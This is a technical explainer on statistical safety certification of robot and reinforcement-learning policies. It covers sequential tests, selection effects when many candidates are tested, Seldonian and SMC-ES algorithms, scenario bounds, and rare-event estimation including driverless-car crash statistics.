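In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP needed between 19 and 23 trials of each policy to detect the difference, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. In a task of placing a carrot on a plate, two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and neither STEP nor the other sequential methods reached a decision. STEP had its largest advantage over the other methods in a simulated block-stacking task with success rates of 0% and 3%, where it took 225 trials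 per policy and the two alternatives took 329 and 417. Safety violations are also typically rare, so this case is the most relevant to comparing p between policies.

A March 2026 successor, N-SCORE, can compare partial scores as well as successes and failures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use the betting idea directly. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials they multiply it by

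1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet. The evaluator can adjust ξ using earlier trials but not the current one. If the new policy is no better on average, X has no tendency to grow, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. With ξ = 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough.

They replayed recorded trials from an earlier study of robot manipulation, covering five simulated tasks and five hardware tasks. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies, counting the full allocation when a method reached no decision.

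| Tasks | Fixed number | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Hardware | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 |

With partial scores, N-SCORE saved 70% of the simulated trials and 43% of the hardware trials. An older betting method needed slightly fewer hardware trials, 260. These percentages depend on the size of the original study, which ran 200 simulated or 50 hardware trials per policy and task. If it had run twice as many, the percentage savings would have been much larger for the same stopping times.

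For a limit on p, the relevant columns are those for success or failure, which show savings of 22% to 36%. Partial scores allow quicker decisions because they give more information about how much of the task a robot completed. But a test on partial scores compares averages, and a policy with a better average can still break the safety rule more often.

Snyder and colleagues also state their main theorem as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test declared it better. The proof relies on Ville's inequality, which only limits the probability that the test declares a policy better when it isn't. Confusing these two probabilities is a common mistake, and the theorem's wording encourages it.

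A test that stops early still assumes that its trials are independent. In the towel experiment, each policy's 50 trials were ten repetitions of five starting arrangements, so a decision after 19 trials may be much weaker evidence about other arrangements.

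## Testing many candidates and training on the results

The tests described so far apply to a single frozen policy. Developers usually have many candidates, because they train with several seeds and settings and save copies of the network along the way. If they test them all and keep the one with the best result, that result probably overstates how good the policy is, because the differences between candidates' results are partly luck. Some methods also train on the episodes that a candidate failed, so each new candidate depends on the outcome of earlier tests.

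### Sixty candidates and one test

Suppose a laboratory tests 60 candidates against a limit of 2% at 95% confidence, which takes 149 episodes without a violation. Suppose also that all 60 are infeasible, with p just above 2%. Each passes with probability 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%, so the test works as promised for each of them. But if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

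1 − (1 − 0.049)⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

On average, about three of the sixty pass. If the laboratory deploys one of them and reports 149 clean episodes and 95% confidence, its report is accurate about that policy's test. But the procedure as a whole deploys an infeasible policy 95% of the time. Testing this many is not unusual. PSyCo's checks every 1,000 training episodes add up to 60 in one run on Particle Dance, so anyone who kept the first policy to pass would have this problem.

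Picking the policy with the lowest observed violation rate has the same effect. If 60 policies each break the rule in 5% of episodes and each is tested for 100 episodes, a given policy has a 3.7% chance of at most one violation. The chance that the best of the 60 has at most one is about 90%. Its observed rate would then be 1% or less, although its true violation probability p is 5%.

A good candidate in the group doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one of the 60 has p = 0.1% and the others are still just above 2%. The good one has an 86% chance of passing the 149-episode test, but on average about three bad ones pass too. If risky behaviour earns more reward, a laboratory that picks the passing policy with the highest reward will probably pick a bad one.

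One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which GS and colleagues used for their grids of test settings. Each candidate is allowed a sixtieth of the permitted 5% error, which raises the requirement from 149 clean episodes to 351. The chance that any infeasible candidate passes is then at most 5%. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 600 candidates would need 465 episodes each. However, the stricter test also rejects more feasible candidates. A policy with p = 0.5% completes 149 clean episodes 47% of the time, but 351 only 17% of the time.

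The correction is valid whether or not the candidates' results are independent. Evaluators often give every candidate the same random starts, so one difficult start can make several fail together. If the results are independent, an exact calculation reduces the requirement by one episode, to 350.

The other remedy is to choose one policy by any method and then test it on new episodes. Only the new results count, so it doesn't matter how lucky the earlier ones were.

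| Procedure | Episodes per candidate | New episodes for the chosen policy | Total | Largest chance of accepting an infeasible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 149 | 0 | 8,940 | 95% |
| δ divided by 60 | 351 | 0 | 21,060 | 5% |
| Fresh test of one policy | 149 | 149 | 9,089 | 5% |
| Short trial, then fresh test | 20 | 149 | 1,349 | 5% |

The fresh test needs far fewer episodes, and the first stage can be as short as the laboratory likes. A very short first stage may pick a poor policy, but that policy will then probably fail the fresh test. However, the laboratory gets only one attempt, because moving on to the runner-up after a failure is another round of selection. It can allow for this by naming three finalists in advance and giving each a third of δ, which takes 203 new episodes per finalist.

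### Algorithms that can return nothing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, built the fresh test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm has to satisfy

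P(g(solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a limit on violations, g would be p − ε. The probability refers to the data that the algorithm happens to receive, so a Seldonian algorithm returns an unacceptable solution from at most a share δ of possible datasets. The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
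3. Use the second part to compute a bound on g for that candidate, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The option to return no policy is essential because in some problems no policy is feasible, and an algorithm that must always return one can't guarantee safety in those cases. But returning nothing always counts as acceptable behaviour, so an algorithm that never returns a policy satisfies the definition. A fair comparison of Seldonian algorithms therefore has to include how often each one finds a solution.

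Step 2 uses the first part of the data to predict whether a candidate will pass the safety test. Without this step, the algorithm would pick the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that seemed safe, which would often be so close to the limit that it had little chance of passing. The prediction makes the search leave a margin, which is larger when the second part of the data is small.

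Thomas and colleagues applied the design to predicting students' grades without a large difference in errors between men and women, and to adjusting insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. In the insulin problem, the data came from dosing policies other than the candidate, so the algorithm had to reweight those records to estimate how the candidate would have performed. Reweighting adds uncertainty that a tester can avoid by running the candidate. They call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its safety test relies on an approximation, such as treating the sample mean as normally distributed. The true error rate of such an algorithm can exceed the stated one, a weakness that Budde and colleagues measured in model-checking tools.

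Holding back more episodes for testing makes a policy that meets the limit more likely to pass, but leaves fewer for training. Suppose an engineer can run 1,000 episodes on a physical robot and must show with 95% confidence that the violation probability p is below 1%. A test that allows no violations takes 299 episodes and leaves 701 for training, but a policy with p = 0.5% passes it only 22% of the time. Allowing two violations raises this to 39%, but the test then takes 628 episodes and leaves 372 for training.

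The held-out episodes also lose their value if the engineer changes the training settings after a failure and reuses the same test data. After enough attempts, some candidate will pass just because it suits those episodes. An engineer who expects to make five attempts can allot a fifth of δ to each. New test episodes are easy to generate in a simulator, so a method can test and retrain many times.

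### How SMC-ES alternates training and testing

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) does this for simulated walking robots. Its algorithm combines evolutionary strategies (ES), the kind of search that PSyCo uses, with statistical model checking (SMC). It returns a policy and certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a fraction ε of episodes violate the specification. The paper sets both ε and δ to 1%.

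The algorithm works with scenarios. A scenario is a starting state together with every random disturbance during the episode, so running the same policy in the same scenario always gives the same result. This makes it possible to store a failure and train on it later. The loop is:

1. Draw a set of starting states and keep a few that represent the rest well.
2. Search for a network that has no violations in any stored scenario and whose lowest reward across them, γ, is as high as possible.
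3. Draw new scenarios at random and check the network in each. An episode fails if it has a violation or if its reward is below a threshold set slightly under γ.
4. If no episode fails, return the network. Otherwise, add failed scenarios to the stored set and go back to step 2.

The search makes pairs of altered networks by adding a random change to the weights in one and subtracting it in the other. It simulates both and moves the weights towards the better one. To save time, it uses only the stored scenarios with the worst combinations of reward and violations. The first search uses the average result over these scenarios, while later ones use the worst result and change the network more slowly.

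Earlier work also alternated between search and testing. Zhang, Sankaranarayanan and Somenzi did so in *Statistically Sound Verification and Optimization for Complex Systems* to choose design parameters for systems with random variations. Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025) applied the approach in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* to an industrial control system whose model has 1,276 equations, and found solutions within a few hours on an ordinary workstation. Curcio and colleagues take their testing procedure from that work and mainly add a search that can handle neural networks.

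### Results and computing cost

Curcio and colleagues first ran the safety check on 25 policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained networks. The policies were trained for four walking tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The result depended only on whether the robot entered an unsafe state, such as falling over, and not on the policy's reward. Six policies passed, four of them on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

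They then trained their own policy for each task, and all four passed the stricter check that includes reward. The table compares the certified reward with the best mean reward among ten learning algorithms in the literature. On each task, that best mean came from one of the five algorithms that produced none of the 25 published policies.

| Task | Published policies that passed | Certified reward of SMC-ES | Best published mean reward | Certified reward with noise | Computing time on one CPU |
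|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0 of 4 | 12,240 | 11,888 | 10,978 | 10,911 hours |
| Ant | 1 of 7 | 6,505 | 10,133 | 5,766 | 5,754 hours |
| Walker2d | 1 of 7 | 6,482 | 7,397 | 4,722 | 3,205 hours |
| Hopper | 4 of 7 | 3,763 | 4,104 | 3,272 | 2,891 hours |

The humanoid result is impressive because the reward that at least 99% of episodes should reach is higher than the best published average. On Ant, four other algorithms had a higher average reward, and the best of them was more than 50% higher.

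For the column with noise, Curcio and colleagues trained new policies with random sensor and motor errors that had a standard deviation of 1%. These policies all passed too, but with lower certified rewards. The figures don't show how the original policies would perform with noise.

SMC-ES was also used to train policies for the six velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, with the added requirement that robots able to fall must stay upright. All six policies passed with no violations. The paper compares them with published results for eight safe-learning algorithms on the same tasks. Only two of those 48 results have a mean cost of zero, and both have slightly higher rewards than SMC-ES. On the Swimmer task, SMC-ES had a certified reward of 158, while the other algorithms had mean rewards of at most 109 and all exceeded the speed limit.

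These comparisons need care because the eight algorithms are designed to keep average cost within a budget, not at zero. Curcio and colleagues also mark all eight with a cross, which here means only that the policies have no certificate, because the figures come from the literature and nobody ran the check on those policies. In the table of 25 policies, a cross means that a policy failed the check.

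The failures of the 19 published policies are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a policy can fail after a single violation. Curcio and colleagues state that a pass takes well over 1,000 consecutive episodes, and a policy with p = 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has at least one violation in 1,000 episodes about 63% of the time. Without the number of violations, a reader can't tell which of the 19 are infeasible. Failing at a 1% limit also doesn't show that the published policies "generally fail to satisfy any safety guarantees", as Curcio and colleagues conclude, since a policy with p = 3% would meet a limit of 5%.

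The method requires a lot of computation. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 15 months on one. The ordinary algorithms took between 4 and 20 hours on a single graphics card, depending on the task. Adding more processors has diminishing returns. On a simpler task, going from 128 to 1,024 processors cut the time from 4.05 hours to 1.02, so eight times as many processors made training about four times as fast. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to the time spent sending network weights between machines, which a known technique could reduce.

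Most of this computation probably goes into the search, which simulates many altered networks at every step. The final check takes about as many episodes as it would for any other policy. An engineer could therefore train a policy with an algorithm that uses less computation and get the same kind of certificate, as the published Hopper policies show. SMC-ES seems most useful on tasks like Humanoid, where none of the published policies passed. But those policies learned to stay upright from a bonus in the reward, so it is unclear whether an algorithm that uses less computation would also have passed if it had a strict safety constraint.

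### What repeated checks guarantee

SMC-ES runs a check after every search and stops at the first pass, which creates the same selection problem as testing 60 candidates. The published algorithm uses the same δ for every check. The proof by Curcio and colleagues applies a theorem about a single check to the final check and does not account for the earlier ones.

If each check uses the full δ, the chance of returning an infeasible policy after up to K checks can be as high as about Kδ, or about 10% for ten checks at δ = 1%. If the number of checks is unlimited, a search that produces only policies that slightly violate the constraint will eventually find one that passes the test.

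A user needs confidence in the output of the whole loop. Picchiami, in *Methods and tools for design and verification of Intelligent Systems*, states such a guarantee for a similar design algorithm: with probability 1 − δ, the controller it returns has an error probability below ε. For this guarantee to follow from the individual checks, their error allowances must add up to no more than δ.

If the number of checks has a maximum, each check can use an equal share of δ. If it doesn't, the first check can use half of δ, the second a quarter and so on, or the ith check can use 6δ/(π²i²), the schedule described earlier for confidence sequences. The table shows how many clean episodes each option requires for ε = δ = 1%.

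| How the checks share δ | First check | Tenth check | Hundredth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| Equal parts, at most ten checks | 688 | 688 | Not available |
| Halving each time | 528 | 1,148 | 7,355 |
| 6δ/(π²i²) | 508 | 966 | 1,425 |

Sharing δ adds few episodes compared with the search, especially under the last schedule. These figures all assume that each check uses new episodes. SMC-ES meets this assumption because it trains on the failed scenarios and draws different ones for the next check.

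The missing correction may not matter for the published results. A single test at ε = δ = 1% needs 459 clean episodes, and SMC-ES's policies had to complete well over 1,000. A policy with p just above 1% completes 1,000 clean episodes only 0.0043% of the time. If every check required at least 1,000 clean episodes, the total chance of error stays below 1% for up to 231 checks. The proof still needs the correction because the published algorithm allows shorter tests and longer runs.

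### The humanoid that "never falls"

Curcio and colleagues write that their policy guarantees that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state". Their certificate establishes only that, with 99% confidence, the robot falls in at most 1% of episodes.

With 1,000 episodes and no falls, the long test supports a somewhat better upper bound on p, 0.46% at 99% confidence. A robot with p = 0.46% would still fall 4.6 times on average in the next 1,000 episodes, and the chance of at least one fall would be about 99%. More episodes without a fall would lower the bound but never bring it to zero.

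The phrase "regardless of its initial state" is also too strong. The check draws starting states from the simulator's default distribution, and the certificate limits the share of those starts that lead to a failure. The robot could still fall every time from some starts, as long as they make up no more than 1% of the distribution. The certificate doesn't cover starts outside the distribution, such as those where the robot is already tipping over.

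The certified reward of 12,240 has the same limitation. It is a level that at least 99% of episodes should reach, and the lowest possible reward may be far below it. In their theory, Curcio and colleagues call the value an optimistic estimate of the true minimum. It would be accurate to say that the robot did not fall in over 1,000 random test episodes, which shows with 99% confidence that it falls in at most 1% of episodes from the same distribution.

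### Getting a bound from the training samples

Training samples can sometimes support a bound themselves, which helps when data are scarce and holding some back for a test seems wasteful. The control theorists Calafiore, Campi and Garatti showed this with the scenario approach.

In the simplest example, the tester chooses only one number. The tester runs a frozen policy for N episodes and sets a threshold at the lowest reward seen, so all N episodes meet it. If the episodes are independent and there are no ties, a new episode is as likely as any of the first N to have the lowest reward of all N + 1. It therefore falls below the threshold with probability 1/(N + 1), even though the tester chose the threshold to fit the other episodes.

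The same argument works for designs with d adjustable numbers if the problem is convex, which roughly means that the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. In such problems, at most d of the sampled scenarios determine the best design, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. A new scenario can break the design only if it would have been one of those that matter, and by symmetry the chance of that is at most d/(N + 1). For a bound on p with confidence 1 − δ, N has to be large enough that

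Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ.

The same formula applies to an ordinary test that allows d − 1 violations. Fitting ten numbers to the samples therefore requires as many episodes as a separate test that allows nine violations. For ε = δ = 1%, fitting one number requires 459 episodes and fitting ten requires about 1,870.

A policy network can have thousands of weights. With 5,000, the formula would require more than half a million episodes, and it wouldn't apply anyway because training a network isn't a convex problem. The stored scenarios in SMC-ES also aren't a random sample. The algorithm selects some because they are representative and others because the policy failed in them, so success in all of them doesn't give a bound on p. Researchers who use the scenario approach for learned policies therefore usually freeze the network and fit something much simpler to its episodes.

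PAS ("probably approximately safe") uses a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is zero or positive where the policy's behaviour seems safe and negative elsewhere. The method runs the trained policy many times and fits this function to the recorded episodes. It doesn't need a model of the environment. The result gives an engineer a bound on p and also indicates the states in which the policy is likely to behave unsafely.

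In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) extend PAS by fitting two boundaries, a strict one that tolerates few violations and a looser one that tolerates more. They call the states between the two "tentatively unsafe". A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress states into a few numbers and to generate new states from those numbers. They use it to generate tentatively unsafe states and train the policy further from there. They report that this narrows the gap between their bounds more than adding random disturbances or exploring randomly does.

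They also label whole episodes instead of individual states, as PAS did. This allows rules such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed, which no single state can violate. Their boundaries are linear functions, which keeps the number of fitted values small.

As with SMC-ES, further training changes the policy, so the old bounds no longer apply. An engineer has to run the new policy and fit the boundaries again, using episodes from the ordinary distribution of starting states. Episodes from the generated states can't count towards the bound, because the method picked those states for being doubtful.

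Prashant and Easwaran also assume that every starting state is safe. The strict version of the grid problem breaks this assumption, because the robot and the obstacle start on the same cell in 4% of episodes. Prashant and Easwaran suggest removing unsafe starts from the training distribution. This makes the assumption true, but the bound applies only to the remaining starts. A user who can't prevent unsafe starts in practice will see more violations.

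An engineer who only needs a bound on p can run a Clopper-Pearson test on the frozen policy, which is simpler than a barrier certificate and takes fewer episodes because nothing has to be fitted. A barrier certificate is worth the extra effort if the engineer will use its map of safe states, for example to decide where to train next.

### Carrying a bound to a changed policy

All the methods above need new test episodes whenever the policy changes. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) avoids this by limiting the size of the change. It starts with a base policy known to be fairly safe, bounds its violation probability, and calculates how much worse a modified version could be.

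The bound for the base policy is an ordinary test result. Cloete and colleagues derive it from the scenario approach, but they fit nothing to the episodes, so their formulas are the same as the zero-violation rule and the Clopper-Pearson bound. They choose the confidence level after collecting the episodes, which is risky if the choice depends on the result.

The next step requires policies that choose actions at random, with a known probability for each action in each state. SPoRt requires that the new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as the base policy does. The probability of a particular episode is the probability of its start, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Changing the policy affects only one of the two factors at each step, and increases it by at most α. Over H steps, no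 episode can become more than αᴴ times as likely. Adding up all the episodes that contain a violation gives

p_new ≤ αᴴ · p_base.

The derivation requires no knowledge of the environment, as long as the environment stays the same. But αᴴ grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose a test has shown that the base policy's p is at most 0.1%, and the new policy is allowed a p of up to 1%. Then αᴴ can be at most 10. In many robot tasks, the policy draws each action from a normal distribution. The last column shows how far the new policy can move the mean of that distribution when there is one action variable.

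| Episode length H | Largest α | Largest shift in the mean action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.26 | 22% of the base policy's standard deviation |
| 50 steps | 1.047 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 steps | 1.0023 | 0.23% |

For the 1,000-step episodes of the usual benchmarks, the new policy has to be almost identical to the old one. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is very conservative for long episodes and recommend it for short ones. It is conservative because it assumes that, at every step, the change in the policy makes a violation more likely by the full factor α. Most changes probably have no such effect, so the true p may be far below the bound.

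The new policy also has to be less random than the base policy. If both normal distributions had the same width but different means, the ratio between them would grow without limit for extreme actions. A more random base policy therefore leaves more room for changes, though its randomness may itself cause violations. If the base policy always takes the same action in a given state, as the grid robot does, the new policy can't differ from it.

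SPoRt trains within these limits using an algorithm called Projected PPO. At every step, a task network outputs a distribution over actions, and the algorithm replaces it with the closest one that satisfies the limit. This takes milliseconds on a desktop computer. Since the robot acts only on the corrected distribution, the bound also holds during training, which is unusual. The bound applies to each episode separately, so a long training run can still include violations.

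When a good simulator is available, testing the new policy directly is usually better. Showing that its p is at most 1% takes about a tenth as many clean episodes as showing that the base policy's p is at most 0.1%. SPoRt is more useful when testing a new policy would be dangerous, for example when a robot has to learn a new task on a factory floor where a cautious older policy has already run for thousands of episodes.

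A bound derived from a test of the base policy doesn't need a correction for selection. If the base policy's true p is within its bound, the derived bound holds for every policy within the factor α, whether a laboratory tries one or 60. The only chance of error is in the single test of the base policy, so the laboratory can pick whichever of these policies earns the most reward and keep the original confidence.

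## Violations too rare to appear in ordinary testing

A few hundred episodes without a violation can support a limit of 1%, but some violations are unacceptable even at a rate of one in a million. At that limit, the zero-violation rule requires about 3/ε, or 3 million, clean episodes for 95% confidence. A physical robot running one-minute episodes nonstop would need 5.7 years to complete them, while a simulator running 100 episodes a second would need a little over eight hours.

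Engineers often state limits per hour instead. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours, they would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

### The arguments of 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test systems such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their limit was one failure per billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. A system at that limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. They examined three ways to shorten the test and found that none shortens it enough.

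Testers can extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program reduced its failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit once testers had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

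Testers can also run the system faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month, they could test 1.14 million years of inputs in 16 days, at a tenth of a second per input. An aircraft controller receives ten or more inputs a second and typically uses most of its computer's capacity, so Butler and Finelli saw little room for acceleration. Large-scale simulation has weakened this objection. With 1,000 processors, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, testers could simulate 1.14 million years in about 14 months, although the result would apply to the simulator rather than the real system.

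The third way is redundancy. If two controllers each fail in one episode out of 10,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together in one out of 100 million. But if 1% of the first controller's failures occur in situations that also defeat the second, the joint rate is one in a million, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates, because joint failures are too rare to observe. The problem seems at least as serious for two policies trained in the same simulator, because training may have left out the same dangerous situation for both.

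Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. Suppose a tester starts with a uniform prior on p and sees N clean episodes. The probability that the next M episodes are also clean is

(N + 1)/(N + M + 1).

Under a uniform prior on the violation rate, a policy that completes N test episodes without a violation has about a 50% chance of completing another N without one. After 3 million clean test episodes, the chance of completing 300 million episodes in use without a violation is about 1%. A tester who wants to claim a higher chance needs a more optimistic prior, and has to justify it with evidence other than the test.

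Later work has largely accepted this limit. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that testers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

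### What driverless mileage can show

Testing driverless cars is the best-known attempt to measure a very low failure rate in practice. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

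A real fleet would probably have some deaths. If its true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need to drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing a significant difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If its rate were only 5% lower, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, added that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, so wide deployment would be the true test.

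Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers on similar streets counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo has published. The expected number of deaths is only a rough guide because it uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate, which includes motorways and other places where these cars don't drive.

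| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Can the data show a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | Yes |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | Yes |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| Deaths | About 3 | Not given separately | No |

The result for serious injuries is strong even though it rests on three crashes. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 85%. Detecting a reduction this large takes far fewer miles than the billions Kalra and Paddock estimated for a small improvement.

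Even zero deaths would not quite have been enough to show that the fleet was safer than human drivers. With three deaths expected, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 5% of the time. Waymo states that its mileage is too small for a significant result on fatalities. If its fatality rate were 80% below the national one, it would need about 580 million miles for an 80% chance of showing a difference. Kalra and Paddock's approximate formula gives 177 million, but this must be too low, because even a fleet with zero deaths would need 275 million. The formula fails here because it assumes a large number of events. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles through March, and the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

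A count of zero can be weak evidence of safety, as Waymo's results by city show. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles, and it lists each city as a 100% reduction. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have none about 15% of the time. That probability is about 3% for Austin and 0.004% for Los Angeles.

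*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also reports a reduction in crashes. It uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, based on a small sample. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the companies by comparing the mix of crash types, but this method can't show whether any of them crashes less often.

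The human benchmark introduces uncertainty that the confidence intervals don't include. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark for this. Without the adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700 and the reduction from 82% to 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can cause a larger error. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, which is also one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would therefore make the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

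The claim in the title of Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) still holds for deaths, but the evidence now points clearly to fewer injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that this evidence doesn't carry over to other roads, because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

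The 271.3 million miles also do not give p for a fixed policy, because they combine many software releases. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for each. The total shows how the service has performed, but a new release could be better or worse. Waymo therefore uses other means, including simulation and a written safety case, to decide whether a release is ready, and treats the crash statistics as a check afterwards.

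### Importance sampling

In a simulator, a tester can choose which conditions to run. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this by giving each violation a weight. If f(x) is the probability density of condition x in the test distribution and g(x) its density in the distribution the tester actually uses, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), summed over the runs with a violation.

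Suppose the outcome of each episode depends on a single gust of wind whose strength follows a standard normal distribution, and the policy violates the constraint when the strength exceeds 4. The violation probability p is then 0.0000317, or about one in 32,000. With ordinary sampling over N episodes, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 3.2 million episodes.

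The tester can instead draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, with the same standard deviation. Half of the runs then break the rule, and a gust of strength x gets the weight e^(8−4x). A violation at 4 counts as 0.00034 of a violation and one at 5 as 0.000006. The average squared weight, counting safe runs as zero, is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. Dividing this by p² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.51 per run. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 451 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than before.

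But if the policy also breaks the rule when the gust is below −4, the true p doubles to 0.0000633. The tester who samples around 4 would draw such a gust about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs, so the 451 runs will look exactly as before, with an estimate near 0.0000317 and a reported error of 10%.

| Gusts drawn from | Dangerous gusts | True p | Runs for a reported error of 10% | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
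| The test distribution | Above 4 | 0.0000317 | 3.2 million | 0.0000317 |
| A normal centred on 4 | Above 4 | 0.0000317 | 451 | 0.0000317 |
| A normal centred on 4 | Above 4 or below −4 | 0.0000633 | 451 | 0.0000317 |
| Two normals, at 4 and −4, equally often | Above 4 or below −4 | 0.0000633 | 451 | 0.0000633 |

In theory the method is still unbiased in the third row, because the one run in 1.6 quadrillion would have a weight of tens of billions and make up the difference. But a sample of 451 runs will almost certainly not include such a run. The reported error comes from the spread of the observed weights, so it can't reflect a region the sample never reached.

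The last row shows that covering both dangers takes no more runs, but a tester would do so only if they already suspected the second one. A common precaution is to draw some of the runs, say a tenth, from the ordinary test distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, and a violation in an unsuspected region would stand out. But a run still has to reach that region. To rule out an unknown danger with probability above ε, the ordinary tenth alone would need about 3/ε clean episodes, the number importance sampling was meant to avoid.

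Long episodes make the weights much harder to control because the weights multiply over the episode. If an episode contains 1,000 independent gusts and the tester shifts the mean of each by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the square of the average weight, so a handful of episodes can dominate the estimate. Cloete and colleagues' bound for modified policies weakened over long episodes for the same reason. Importance sampling therefore works best when the tester can attribute the danger to a few moments or starting conditions and change only those.

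### Multilevel splitting

Splitting avoids weights by breaking a rare event into less rare stages. Physicists developed it around 1950 to study particles passing through shielding. For a robot that must not touch an obstacle, the stages could be a series of shrinking distances. The tester runs ordinary episodes until some come within the first distance, saves the simulator's state at those moments, and starts new runs from the saved states. Some of these reach the second distance, and the tester repeats the procedure until the robot touches the obstacle. The estimate of p is the product of the shares of runs that pass each stage.

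If a violation requires passing through six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, its probability p is one in a million. If the tester starts n runs per stage and the stages behave independently, the relative variance of the estimate is about 6 × 0.9/(0.1n). A relative error of 10% then requires n = 5,400, or 32,400 partial runs in total, while ordinary sampling would need 100 million full episodes for the same relative error.

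The method needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, and enough randomness after each restart for the copies to diverge. If the starting state determines the whole episode, every copy repeats the original, so the tester has to vary the starting states instead. The assumption that runs are independent is also optimistic, because many late-stage runs may descend from a few early ones.

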